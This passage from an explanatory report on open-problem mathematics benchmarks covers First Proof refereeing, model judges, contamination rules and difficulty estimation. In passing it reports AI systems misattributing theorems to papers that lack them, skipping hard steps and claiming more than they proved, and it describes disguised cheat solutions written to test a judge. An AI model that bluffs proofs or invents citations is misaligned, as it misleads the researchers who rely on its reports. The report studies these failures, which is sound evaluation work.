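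Problem 652 is an example of recombination. It concerns $n$ points in the plane, $k$ of which each have fewer than $\alpha\sqrt{n}$ different distances to the other points, and asks whether $\alpha$ must grow without limit as $k$ grows. The proof uses circles centred on each of the $k$ points, one for each different distance from that point to another. Each remaining point lies on $k$ of these circles, one around each centre. A 1998 theorem by Pach and Sharir limits how often points can lie on that many circles, and comparing this limit with the actual count shows that $\alpha$ must be at least a constant times $k^{1/4}$. Nobody seems to have published this answer before, but a specialist who knew the theorem could have found it quickly.

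Problem 1051 is less clear-cut. It asks whether the sum of $1/(a_n a_{n+1})$ must be irrational when the whole numbers $a_n$ grow fast enough. Aletheia proved that it must, and its argument doesn't seem to follow any earlier one directly, although it uses a classical approach to irrationality. Mathematicians and AI systems later extended the argument into a research paper. Most published mathematics also builds on known methods, so using a classical approach can't disqualify a proof from counting as new.

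Even comparing two proofs takes judgement. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom sorted GPT-6 Astra's six disproofs of the conjecture about nearly bipartite graphs into three distinct arguments. They call the distinction subtle and subjective, and expect that forming a proper opinion will take time. Deciding whether a proof contains a significant new idea requires comparing it with all earlier work, including work that was never written down. Feng and colleagues think it plausible that people had already found all four of their apparently new solutions and considered them too minor to publish.

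An overlooked solution is less likely when a problem has attracted many papers and partial results. Bloom gives the unit distance conjecture as an example. A solution to such a problem doesn't necessarily contain a new idea, since even a famous problem can be solved by a known method with a small change that everyone had missed.

### What to do once an item is solved

Epoch AI retires solved problems from FrontierMath: Open Problems, but a solved problem can still be useful in a separate rediscovery set. *OpenFrontiers* moved four newly solved problems into such a set after rechecking an early version of its benchmark. One was whether $\zeta(5)$, the sum of $1/n^5$ over all positive whole numbers $n$, is irrational.

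Each solved problem needs the date of the earliest public solution, the names of any AI systems behind it, and a note on how well the solution has been checked. *OpenFrontiers* checked 85 of its 110 solved problems itself, by compiling a complete Lean proof or recomputing a finite example. Another 21 have outside support, such as publication, and four still await verification.

The item's text may also give away the answer. At least 35 of the Lean files that *OpenFrontiers* used as sources contain the answer to a solved problem, so the builders kept those files out of the test environment. They also rewrote comments that hinted at the answer in 47 of their own files and replaced recognisable problem names with codes.

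The rule about model families is a sensible addition to the cutoff rule that Adamczewski recommends, but it excludes many problems. With a cutoff of 30 June 2026, 30 of the 40 solved problems are clean for Anthropic's models and 15 for OpenAI's, but only 13 are clean for both. A fair comparison of the two companies' models would have to use those 13, so one extra solution would change a score by almost eight percentage points. Builders therefore need a steady supply of newly solved problems, preferably solved by people rather than AI models.

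If a problem turns out to have been solved before the test began, the builder should remove it from every model's open-problem score, including the scores of models that failed it. A model that solved it closed-book can still be credited with a possible rediscovery. Solutions found with live web access should go in a separate column, with a note on whether the agent opened a page containing the solution.

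## Who can judge a written proof?

Most open problems call for a proof in prose, which someone has to read. A Lean proof avoids this, but only 42% of the 372 results that Leech and colleagues counted in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean certificate.

*First Proof* holds that, for now, a proof has to be judged by an expert in the field. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to grade proofs, on problems chosen so that the decisive steps are fairly easy to check. Other benchmarks use models to discard bad answers and leave the final decision to experts. The best approach depends mainly on how often models accept wrong proofs and reject correct ones.

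### First Proof's first two batches

In February 2026 Abouzaid and colleagues published their ten questions and posted encrypted solutions online, to be released a week later. Anyone could attempt the questions, and nobody formally graded the answers. OpenAI took part, and its *First Proof submissions* explains that for some problems people selected the best of a few attempts. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers found some of the submitted solutions nearly impossible to check and couldn't always tell how much of the work people had done.

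The organisers ran the second batch themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. Mathematicians contributed ten new problems that they had solved but not published, with proofs of at most eight pages. Each AI system had one attempt and 24 hours, without human help. The four systems were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by university teams. A harness is a program that calls a model many times and checks its work. The four systems produced 39 solutions rather than 40, because server errors left one harness without an answer to one problem.

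Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days in June. The solutions carried animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, so the referees didn't know which system had written them. Two or three referees reported on each solution, and the editors then chose one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only stylistic objections | 5 |
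| Minor revisions | Correct but badly written or cited, or with errors that a specialist could fix without a second review | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | No clearly salvageable strategy | 19 |

Either of the first two verdicts counted as a pass, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, passed on six problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and UCLA's harness each passed on five, and Princeton's harness passed on one.

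Some answers could have been either accepted or rejected. One problem concerns coins that each come up heads with probability $p$ and have weights adding up to 1. It asks for which $p$ the total weight of the heads is at least $p$ with probability at least $p$, whatever the weights. The contributors' own proof covers only $p \le 10^{-46}$. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for $p = 1/k$ and for $p = 2/k$ with $k \ge 6$, and gave counterexamples for every $p$ between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. Neither answer is complete, so a marking rule that accepted only complete answers would have rejected both. But all three referees judged ProofCouncil's mathematics correct and new, and recommended minor revisions.

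### What the referees caught

The systems often proved the routine steps in great detail and skipped the hardest one. In a problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but the paper contains no such statement.

Other errors were harder to see. In a problem about a randomly driven equation, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere, and this hid the central difficulty. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would struggle to isolate the mistake. ProofCouncil based another proof on a "fact" that it wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees think the fact is probably true, and they spent a long time looking for ways to prove it. They debated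 asking for major revisions, but the editors rejected the solution.

Richard Schwartz contributed a problem about Möbius bands. Several solutions followed a published paper of his so closely that they reused its labels for points, and two didn't cite it. These proofs passed because the organisers had told referees not to fail correct mathematics over poor citations, although a journal would probably have rejected at least one of them immediately.

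### Separate scores for correctness, writing and credit

For the third batch, whose results came out on 14 October 2026, the organisers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The contributors' proofs could be up to 12 pages long. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if its referees' scores averaged at least 0.5. A wrong solution could score below zero, while a blank or an acknowledged partial result scored zero, which discouraged bluffing.

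| System | Main models | Correct solutions, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, without a harness | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

The models come from First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) and the scores from *From Solvers to Research*. Siege declined five problems and was right on three of the five it attempted. MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra but solved fewer problems than Astra did alone, so a harness doesn't always help.

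The other two scores were lower. First Proof (2026) reports that referees found the citations adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. Four of ProofCouncil's solutions received full marks for exposition, but about a third had a negative average. A correct proof can therefore still leave readers a lot of work to understand it or find out what is new in it. The results of the second and third batches can't be combined into one success rate because both the problems and the scoring changed.

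### The cost in referee time

Thirty people spent two days on the 39 solutions in the second batch, which comes to 60 days of expert time, or about a day and a half per solution. This excludes the time spent recruiting referees, checking the contributors' proofs and writing the final verdicts. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician and one of the organisers, calls grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task" (*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, Howlett, 2026). The organisers paid the referees.

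Thirty referees again took two days to mark the third batch, while Astra's whole run cost $36. If each answer takes a day and a half to mark, marking one answer to each of the 8,313 problems labelled "open" in ResearchMath-14K would take more than 12,000 days, or over 50 working years.

Proofs of open problems would probably take longer to referee, because the referees would not know in advance whether a short solution existed or where the difficulty lay. The *First Proof* referees knew both, since each problem came with a proof that another expert had already checked.

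### Models as judges

Part of the marking is easy to automate. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a language model graded another system's results on the third batch by comparing them with the published answers. This method doesn't check the proofs, and it can't be used on open problems, which have no published answers.

Stanford's *UQ* uses language models, called validators, to screen candidate answers to its forum questions, and people then check the answers that pass. The idea is that a model may be able to recognise a bad answer to a question it can't solve. The paper's examples include answers that passed the validators but that people found to be incorrect.

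*OpenProblemBench* has no human check after the models. Li and colleagues drew candidate questions from a database built from research papers, then searched the source papers and later work for solutions. They kept 82 problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. One physics problem comes from the study of ice. It concerns the number of ways to direct the links in a network, where every point has $d$ links, so that each point has as many links pointing in as out. Linus Pauling estimated the logarithm of this number per point, and the question is whether the error in his estimate vanishes as $d$ grows, regardless of the network's size.

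Seven models each submitted one answer per problem, after up to 12 hours of work without web access. Four models then judged every answer independently. The judges could redo calculations but were not allowed to fill in a missing step themselves. They judged the following numbers of answers to be full solutions:

| Model tested | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Kimi K3 as judge | GLM-5.3 as judge | Qwen3.8-Max as judge |
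|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

All four judges ranked Astra first, with an average solve rate of 14%, but they unanimously accepted only eight of its solutions. Another seven convinced some judges and not others. One of the eight answers the question about Pauling's estimate, and only one is in mathematics. Li and colleagues think the mathematics count is low because of the choice of problems. The mathematics half contains broad, long-standing conjectures, including Goldbach's from 1742, while many of the physics problems require extending a known construction.

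GPT-5.6 Sol gave 22 of its 30 "solved" verdicts (73%) to the two OpenAI models, which received between 37% and 42% of the other judges' "solved" verdicts. GPT-5.6 Sol may favour arguments like its own, or it may be better at finding mistakes in the weaker models' proofs. Nobody can tell which without expert marks. The judges also disagreed about how often answers claimed more than they had proved. Of the 82 answers from GLM-5.3 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol judged that 25 did so, and GLM-5.3 judged that 76 did.

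Li and colleagues warn that the judges may make the same errors, so agreement between them doesn't establish that a proof is right. They recommend having experts mark a sample of the answers without seeing the models' verdicts.

### Judging whether a construction is natural

In qtBench, a benchmark by Cainelli and colleagues, the judge has a narrower job. A program first tests the submission numerically, and the judge then decides whether it explains anything. Cainelli and colleagues chose the problems from the literature and in discussions with specialists. Some problems require a rule that explains the coefficients of polynomials, and nine require a bijection, a pairing that explains why two quantities are distributed in the same way.

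To test the judge, Cainelli and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write an honest solution and a disguised cheat for each of 51 invented problems. One problem is to match up staircase paths made of north and east steps so that the first run of north steps in one path is as long as the last run of east steps in its partner, and vice versa. Both solutions pass every numerical test. The honest one reads each path backwards and swaps north with east. The cheat lists all paths with one pair of run lengths, lists those with the lengths reversed, and matches the two lists by position.

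Astra, now acting as the judge, classified all 102 submissions correctly, in under 14 seconds each. Because only 51 of them were cheats, the true rate at which it accepts cheats could still be as high as about 6%. Astra had also written the cheats, and it might miss one that another model hid differently.

Astra had two hours for each of the real problems, and none of its solutions passed both the program and the judge. OpenAI's internal models proposed solutions to 21 problems. Cainelli and colleagues consider ten genuine and four cheating, and were still assessing the other seven. Three of the ten are counterexamples, each showing that a polynomial has a negative coefficient outside the range the program tests. A rule for counting objects can't produce a negative number, so those three problems had no solution of the kind requested, which the program couldn't have revealed. The builders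 reached all of these verdicts themselves, by informal assessment.

### How often model judges are wrong

Model judges do fairly well on olympiad proofs. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave three inexpensive models each answer along with a correct proof and a marking scheme. When a pass required all three to agree, human graders had failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs. When two votes were enough to pass, the models rejected about 9% of the proofs that humans had passed. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) cites an agreement rate of about 90% among human graders for pass-or-fail marking in competitions.

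Results are worse on more advanced proofs. *GTBench* (2026), a test of graph theory up to graduate level, found mostly moderate agreement between an LLM judge and each of three experts. On the hardest group of questions, the judge marked 82% of GPT-5's answers correct and the experts 81%. Such close totals can hide disagreement about individual proofs, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected proofs cancel out. Experts who checked LemmaBench also found that model judges accept a fair number of wrong proofs.

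The *First Proof* referee reports made it possible to test automatic proof checking directly on research problems. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) used 16 second-batch solutions on which the referees had agreed. Three were correct, and the other 13 contained 24 separate errors in total. GPT-5.5, reading each proof as a whole, found 54% of the errors. About a quarter of its objections matched nothing the referees had reported.

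Barkallah and colleagues also tried splitting each proof into short pieces, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument, and having the model check each one separately. This makes it easier to notice when a later step uses more than an earlier one established. In one olympiad solution, for instance, the model had proved that a set can't contain both a number and its negative, then argued as if all the set's nonzero members had the same sign. On the *First Proof* solutions, this method found 66% of the errors, with about the same share of unmatched objections.

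They also tested both methods on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a specific error. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, missed about 40% of the known errors even after eight passes. It also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, though some may have identified real mistakes the authors hadn't mentioned.

None of these figures measures how often a judge accepts wrong research proofs. A judge that misses one error can still reject the proof for another. The 16 solutions also exclude the cases on which the referees disagreed, and three correct proofs are too few to show how often a judge would reject correct ones.

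### When few answers are correct

Suppose models submit 1,000 answers to open problems and 20 are correct. That 2% solve rate is a little below GPT-6 Astra's 3% on *FrontierMath Erdős*. A judge that accepts 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones will accept 18 correct proofs and 49 wrong ones. Only 27% of the 67 accepted proofs are correct, and the solve rate appears to be 6.7% instead of 2%.

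In general, if a share $p$ of the answers is correct and the judge accepts a share $a$ of correct proofs and a share $f$ of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)f}.$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $a = 0.9$, this gives:

| Wrong proofs the judge accepts | Wrong answers among those accepted | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 | 16% |
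| 5% | 49 | 27% |
| 1% | about 10 | 65% |
| 0.1% | about 1 | 95% |

If half the proofs on a test were correct, the same judge, with a false-acceptance rate of 5%, would be right about 95% of the proofs it accepted. Good results on olympiad problems therefore don't show that a judge is ready for open ones.

In Google DeepMind's run on 700 Erdős problems, the agent's own checking step passed 212 answers, of which 137 were fundamentally flawed and 75 were correct or ambiguous. At most 625 of the 700 answers were therefore wrong, so the step accepted at least 21.9% of the wrong answers.

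In *OpenProblemBench*, a judge that wrongly accepted 5% of failed attempts would credit each model with about four solutions it hadn't found. Most models below Astra averaged six or fewer, so false acceptances could explain nearly all of their scores. Astra's lead is more credible, especially on the eight solutions that all four judges accepted, but no expert has checked even those proofs.

A model judge is much more useful as a filter. In the example with 1,000 answers, experts would read 67 proofs instead of all 1,000. At a day and a half per proof, that would take about 100 days instead of 1,500. The experts would remove the 49 wrong proofs among them, and the benchmark would lose only two correct ones.

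Those two losses would be hard to detect among 933 rejected answers, since a random sample of 50 would probably contain neither. To estimate how many correct proofs the filter rejects, a builder could mix in proofs that experts have already approved, preferably AI-written ones on problems of similar difficulty. The solutions from *First Proof* would suit this, but they are public, so the builder would need new ones for any judge that might have been trained on them.

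## How difficult is an open problem?

Choosing proofs from problems of similar difficulty assumes that someone can measure difficulty. For a competition question, a builder can look up how many contestants solved it. Nobody has solved an open problem, so the builder has to estimate its difficulty from other evidence, such as a specialist's guess, the number of papers on the subject or the failures of a set of models.

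A problem can be hard for people, hard for models, or important, and none of these implies another. Deciding whether $2^{2^{33}}+1$ is prime means testing a number with about 2.6 billion digits, but few mathematicians need the answer. The Jacobian conjecture was important, and people failed to settle it for more than 80 years, yet the counterexample that Claude Fable 5 found is a short list of polynomials.

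### Specialists' guesses and Erdős's prizes

For FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI asked contributors how many mathematicians had made a serious attempt at each problem. For the first 14 problems, the answers ranged from 2–4 to 50–100 mathematicians. Epoch AI also asked how long the mathematician best able to solve the problem would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of success. Those answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years.

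The number of failed attempts is an imperfect measure of an open problem's difficulty. A contributor can count only the attempts they have heard about, and mathematicians rarely publish their failures. The count also gives an afternoon's work the same weight as ten years' work, and if fifty people tried the same method, it includes all fifty attempts.

The time is also hard to estimate because the problem may have no solution that the checking program could accept. Suppose a contributor thinks there is a 60% chance that one exists. To have a 50% chance overall, the solver would need enough time to succeed in five out of six cases where a solution exists. If the contributor thinks the chance that a solution exists is below 50%, no amount of time is enough. Contributors generally stressed that their time guesses were quite possibly "no better than noise". Epoch AI thinks such a wide range still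 carries a little information. That seems fair for the extremes, but it wouldn't justify ranking a two-year problem above a one-year problem.

Paul Erdős offered cash prizes for some of his problems, usually larger ones for those he thought harder. The largest, $10,000, was for a question about unusually long gaps between primes, which mathematicians settled in 2014. These prizes are useful for testing difficulty ratings because each records the judgement of someone with wide knowledge, made long before the solution. But the amounts also reflected how much Erdős wanted an answer, and most of his problems carry no prize. He offered $500 each for the unit distance problem and for problem 1, which is about sets whose subsets all have different sums. GPT-6 Astra's disproof in problem 1 cost $405.

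### Importance as indirect evidence

The four tiers of FrontierMath: Open Problems describe how much a solution would matter. Only the lowest tier's definition mentions previous attempts. When more than one tier seemed plausible, Epoch AI chose the lower one to avoid downgrading a problem after someone had solved it.

Experts disagree about how important a problem is. Thomas Bloom, who sits on the editorial board, writes in Epoch AI's commentary that "mathematical tastes differ widely in the community (and the editorial board)". He expects every mathematician to wonder why some of the problems are on the list. A problem's rating can also change after it is solved. According to Epoch AI, Will Brian had predicted that a solution to his hypergraph problem, the first that AI solved, would be publishable in a standard specialist journal and would probably lead to new questions. Epoch AI later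 removed the problem as not notable enough.

Importance still says something about difficulty, because important problems attract attempts, and the ones that remain open have survived them.

### Age, citations and attention

Failed attempts can be strong evidence that a problem is hard. Suppose half the problems on a list are fairly easy, so that each specialist who tries one has a 30% chance of solving it, and the other half are hard, with a 1% chance per attempt. A problem nobody has tried then has a 50% chance of being hard, even if it is a century old. After ten specialists have independently tried it and failed, that chance rises to 97%.

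Age and citations are useful only as substitutes for the number of attempts, which nobody records. Adamczewski collected both for the 492 conjectures in OEIS Open. For citations, he counted the references on each sequence's OEIS page and the works in the publication database OpenAlex that mention the sequence. The conjectures come from 127 people, but Zhi-Wei Sun proposed 37% of them. For 47% of the conjectures, the sequence's page lists no links or references.

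Even a much-cited sequence can have a neglected conjecture. One sequence in the set lists the smaller prime in each pair of twin primes, which mathematicians have studied for generations. In 2016 Thomas Ordowski and Robert Israel added a conjecture about the factorials of primes to its page, and a model proved it for $5.

A conjecture's age can also be a poor guide to its difficulty. A model proved Paul Barry's 2005 conjecture, that every term of a certain sequence is a Fibonacci number up to sign, at a cost of $3. Solving Peter Bala's 2023 conjecture about a ratio of factorials cost $130, the most of any on Adamczewski's list of solved conjectures. These are extreme cases, and the older conjectures may still be harder on average.

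### Asking a language model which problem looks harder

A language model can estimate a problem's difficulty without solving it. In *Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2025), the model compares problems in pairs, so the method needs no answer key.

Son and colleagues used pairwise comparison to support their claim that ResearchMath-14K is harder than other sets. They drew 90 problems each from ResearchMath-14K, AIME, HLE-Verified and two training sets, AceMath and NuminaMath. GPT-5-mini compared 100 pairs of problems for each of the ten pairings of sets. It judged separately which problem needed more specialised knowledge, more novel thinking and more laborious reasoning.

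They turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If sets $A$ and $B$ have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score for $A$ is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

After each comparison, the rating of $A$ changes to

$$R_A' = R_A + k\,(S_A - E_A),$$

where $S_A$ is 1 if the judge found $A$'s problem harder, 0 if it found $B$'s harder and 0.5 for a draw. Every set started at 1500, with $k = 32$. Suppose the first comparison is between ResearchMath-14K and AIME. Both have the same rating, so the expected score is 0.5. If the judge finds the ResearchMath-14K problem harder, that set gains $32 \times 0.5 = 16$ points and moves to 1516, while AIME drops to 1484.

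ResearchMath-14K finished roughly 400 points above the other sets on all three counts. For a gap of 400, the formula gives $1/(1+10^{-1}) = 10/11$, so the judge should rate the ResearchMath-14K problem harder about 91% of the time, if there are no draws. At that gap, another win adds only 3 points, but a loss subtracts 29 and gives the opponent 29. One surprising verdict near the end can therefore narrow the gap by 58 points, so the final figures are approximate.

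Each rating applies to one of the five sets as a whole, so the ratings can't help a builder pick the hardest of the 14,056 problems. The five sets didn't include FrontierMath or any other test made up entirely of research-level questions by experts. The result supports the claim that ResearchMath-14K looks harder than competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, but it doesn't show how ResearchMath-14K compares with FrontierMath.

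The judge also sees only the wording, which can be a poor guide to difficulty. In 2025 Aspen Meissner conjectured that if you divide each of $1^2, 2^2, \dots, n^2$ by $n$ and add up the remainders, the total is never more than $(n^2-1)/2$. This looks like a competition question, but a model's proof cost $86, the fifth-highest figure on Adamczewski's list, and relies on Dirichlet $L$-functions, an advanced tool from number theory. One of Bala's conjectures, about the coefficients of $e^x/(1-x)^n$, looks more technical, but its proof cost $5.

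*Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (Tabib and Deedar, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o could judge difficulty from wording. GPT-4o labelled 1,825 programming problems as easy, medium or hard and was right 37.75% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. A conventional statistical model that used numerical data as well as features of the text reached 86%. GPT-5-mini may do better than GPT-4o, which is an old model, and comparing two problems may be easier than labelling one. But Son and colleagues didn't check GPT-5-mini's verdicts against people's, and the doctoral students who reviewed their problem statements weren't asked to rate difficulty.

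Their second check was to measure how much models write when they try to solve the problems. They took 86 problems from each set, matched so that the statements were about equally long, and recorded the average length of the reasoning and answer in tokens:

| Set | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchMath-14K | 21,439 | 27,747 |
| HLE-Verified | 32,778 | 22,779 |
| AIME | 7,233 | 6,200 |
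| AceMath | 2,026 | 2,468 |
| NuminaMath | 1,292 | 1,615 |

Both models wrote far more on ResearchMath-14K than on the competition-style sets, in line with the Elo ratings. Their results differed on HLE-Verified, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote about 50% more than on ResearchMath-14K. Response length therefore isn't good evidence of a large gap in difficulty between these two sets. It may understate the difficulty of open problems, though, because a model sometimes stops early when it recognises that a problem is open.

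### What a solution costs

Spending is a more direct measure of difficulty for models. For each solved conjecture in OEIS Open, Adamczewski recorded how much the model had spent when it found the proof, then plotted the share of conjectures solved at each level of spending up to the limit. That share rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, or about three points for every doubling.

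The curve is only an estimate of what a smaller budget would have achieved, because the models were told their limit and may have adjusted their spending to it. The curve had not clearly levelled off by $200 per conjecture, where the best score was 44%. At the same slope, reaching 100% would take another 5.6 tenfold increases in spending, to about $80 million per conjecture. The slope surely wouldn't hold that far, but the calculation shows how quickly extra spending loses its effect.

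The cost of a single solution is a noisier measure because it depends on luck, the provider's prices and how much of the needed theory Lean's library already contains. A low cost can also be a sign of a faulty statement. In 2016 N. J. A. Sloane, the founder of the OEIS, suggested that one sequence was a shifted copy of another that appears in a figure in a paper. A model proved the Lean version for $3, but that version defined the second sequence in terms of the first, which made the claim true by definition.

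For an unsolved conjecture, we know only a lower bound on the cost of solving it. A conjecture that a model failed to solve with a budget of $200 might have needed $210, or the model might be unable to solve it on any budget.

### Estimating difficulty from several models

With results from several models, the simplest measure of difficulty is the share that fail. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) defines it for a problem $p$ and a set of models $M$ as

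$$\widehat{D}_M(p) = \frac{\text{number of models in } M \text{ that fail } p}{\text{number of models in } M},$$

and stresses that the result depends on which models are in the set. In the first test of Epoch AI's 68 Erdős conjectures, GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. On this measure, two conjectures have a difficulty of 0.8 and the other 66 all have a difficulty of 1.

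Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), model $j$ has an ability $\theta_j$, problem $i$ has a difficulty $b_i$, and the chance that the model solves the problem is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-b_i)}}.$$

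A model has a 50% chance of solving a problem when its ability equals the problem's difficulty, and an 88% chance when its ability is two units higher. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave these chances the same. A difficulty of 3 can therefore be interpreted only relative to the models used to estimate it.

For given abilities, the difficulty that best fits the results is the one at which the expected number of solvers equals the actual number, $r_i$:

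$$\sum_j \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-b_i)}} = r_i.$$

If no model solved the problem, $r_i$ is 0. Every term on the left is positive however large $b_i$ is, so the equation has no solution. For five models with an ability of 0, the chance that all five fail is 3% if the difficulty is 0, 53% if it is 2, 97% if it is 5 and 99.98% if it is 10. A higher difficulty always fits the failures better, so the best estimate is infinite.

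An analyst can get a finite number by assuming in advance that extreme difficulties are unlikely. But that number comes from the assumption, and every problem that the same models all failed gets the same estimate. In the Erdős test, 66 of the 68 problems would share one estimate. Similarly, the best-fitting ability of the four models that solved nothing is minus infinity.

The equation also implies that, if every model attempts every problem, a problem's estimated difficulty depends only on how many models solved it, not on which ones. *RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent exception. Two questions were each solved by 13 of its 35 models, but their estimated difficulties were 0.599 and 0.778. *RIDE* attributes the difference to four strong models that solved the first question and failed the second. This form of the theory can't produce such a difference from the 35 models'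 answers alone, so it more likely comes from the 400 simulated test-takers added to the data.

The theory is more useful when different models have attempted different problems, because it can allow for differences in the models' strength. This would suit a benchmark that retires problems as people or models solve them, provided some problems have had both successful and failed attempts. The theory also needs models of widely varying ability. Sun and colleagues used 12 models, with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, for most of their tests, and let each one attempt a question up to 32 times.

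### Problems that are hard for people but not for models

Models and people often find different questions hard. Li and colleagues compared models' results on 2,000 mathematics questions with ratings on a scale designed to reflect how hard competition problems are for people. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.34 and the Kendall rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The Kendall figure means that, for two questions with different ratings, the models' results match the ratings on which is harder roughly 62% of the time. Agreement with people could be higher or lower, because a language model probably assigned the ratings.

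*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation on most of its datasets. Some correlations were negative on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. *M3Kang* (2026) tested models on problems from the Kangaroo contest for schoolchildren. On problems with pictures, most models did better at the levels for older children, probably because a model can often solve the harder problems from the text, whereas some of the easier ones depend on reading the picture.

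*RankLLM* (2026), by contrast, estimates difficulty from the results of 30 models on 35,550 questions and reports 90% agreement with human judgements. Its questions come from several subjects and may vary more in difficulty than those in *RIDE*, which all came from a set chosen for being hard. This could explain some of the agreement, because it is easier to agree that a research question is harder than a school exercise than to rank two competition problems.

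All of these questions have known answers. For open problems, the only human results are failed attempts, and nobody has measured how well those predict which problems models will fail to solve.

### Did ratings made in advance predict which problems fell?

The most direct evidence comes from OpenConjecture, where a language model scored each conjecture before the test for how likely it was to be solved soon. Jenne and colleagues found that the average score was 0.34 for conjectures that models later claimed to prove and 0.26 for those that stayed unresolved. The difference was statistically significant, but the two groups overlapped so much that the score would be little help in predicting the outcome for any single conjecture. No expert had checked the claimed proofs. Failed attempts that were longer or proved more intermediate results were no more likely to be followed by a solution in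 the next round.

The first problem solved by AI in FrontierMath: Open Problems was in the lowest tier. In *Moderately Interesting*, the blogger extrasmall0 counted 15 problems at the time, four of them in that tier. If the tiers were unrelated to difficulty, there would still have been a 27% chance that the first solution came from the lowest one. Five months later, mathematicians working with AI solved the $M_{23}$ polynomial problem, which was rated two tiers higher.

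The result is clearer for whole benchmarks, where judgements made before the tests did predict what models could solve, at least at the extremes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved over 40% of the OEIS conjectures they attempted but none of Bloom's Erdős conjectures, even with a larger budget. Gemini had chosen the OEIS conjectures partly for their suitability for automated proof, while Bloom had chosen his partly for their difficulty. Both tests required Lean proofs, so the format can't explain much of the gap.

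The order in which models solve the problems on a list is a poor measure of difficulty unless models have tried them all. After OpenAI announced solutions to ten well-known problems in August, the blogger thezvi argued in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the main obstacle is often that nobody has asked a model the right question. He quotes a report that two models already available to the public had since proved one of the ten results, the existence of non-sofic groups (groups that finite permutations can't approximate). Those models had an advantage, because whoever chose the problem knew it was solvable and the models may have been able to look up the proof. Still, existing models might have solved some of the ten problems earlier if someone had tried them.

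A fair test of advance ratings would give every problem the same number of attempts by the same models. Epoch AI already runs each model four times on every problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems, and it could compare which problems are solved with the contributors' time estimates. If it had estimates for 50 problems and they were random, the first five problems solved would all come from the half rated easier only about 2.5% of the time.

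## What does a solve rate on open problems show?

The share of open problems that a model solves is hard to interpret without a reliable measure of difficulty, but it is still better evidence than a list of successes. In the 2026 congress lecture, Tao said that most announcements of AI results omit the failures, the costs, the amount of help from mathematicians, and a check on how much of each solution was already in the literature.

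OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) presents ten selected results on problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and puts the cost of each at under $2,000. Willison (2026) noted on the day of the release that OpenAI didn't mention how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. If it had spent $2,000 on each of 100 problems to get these ten solutions, the average cost per solution would have been $20,000.

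Adamczewski and Bloom argue that a benchmark supplies the first three items Tao lists as missing, because the builder reports every result, sets a budget and lets the model work without human guidance. A benchmark prevents a model from repeating a published solution only if the problems really are open.

### Two hundred conjectures chosen at random

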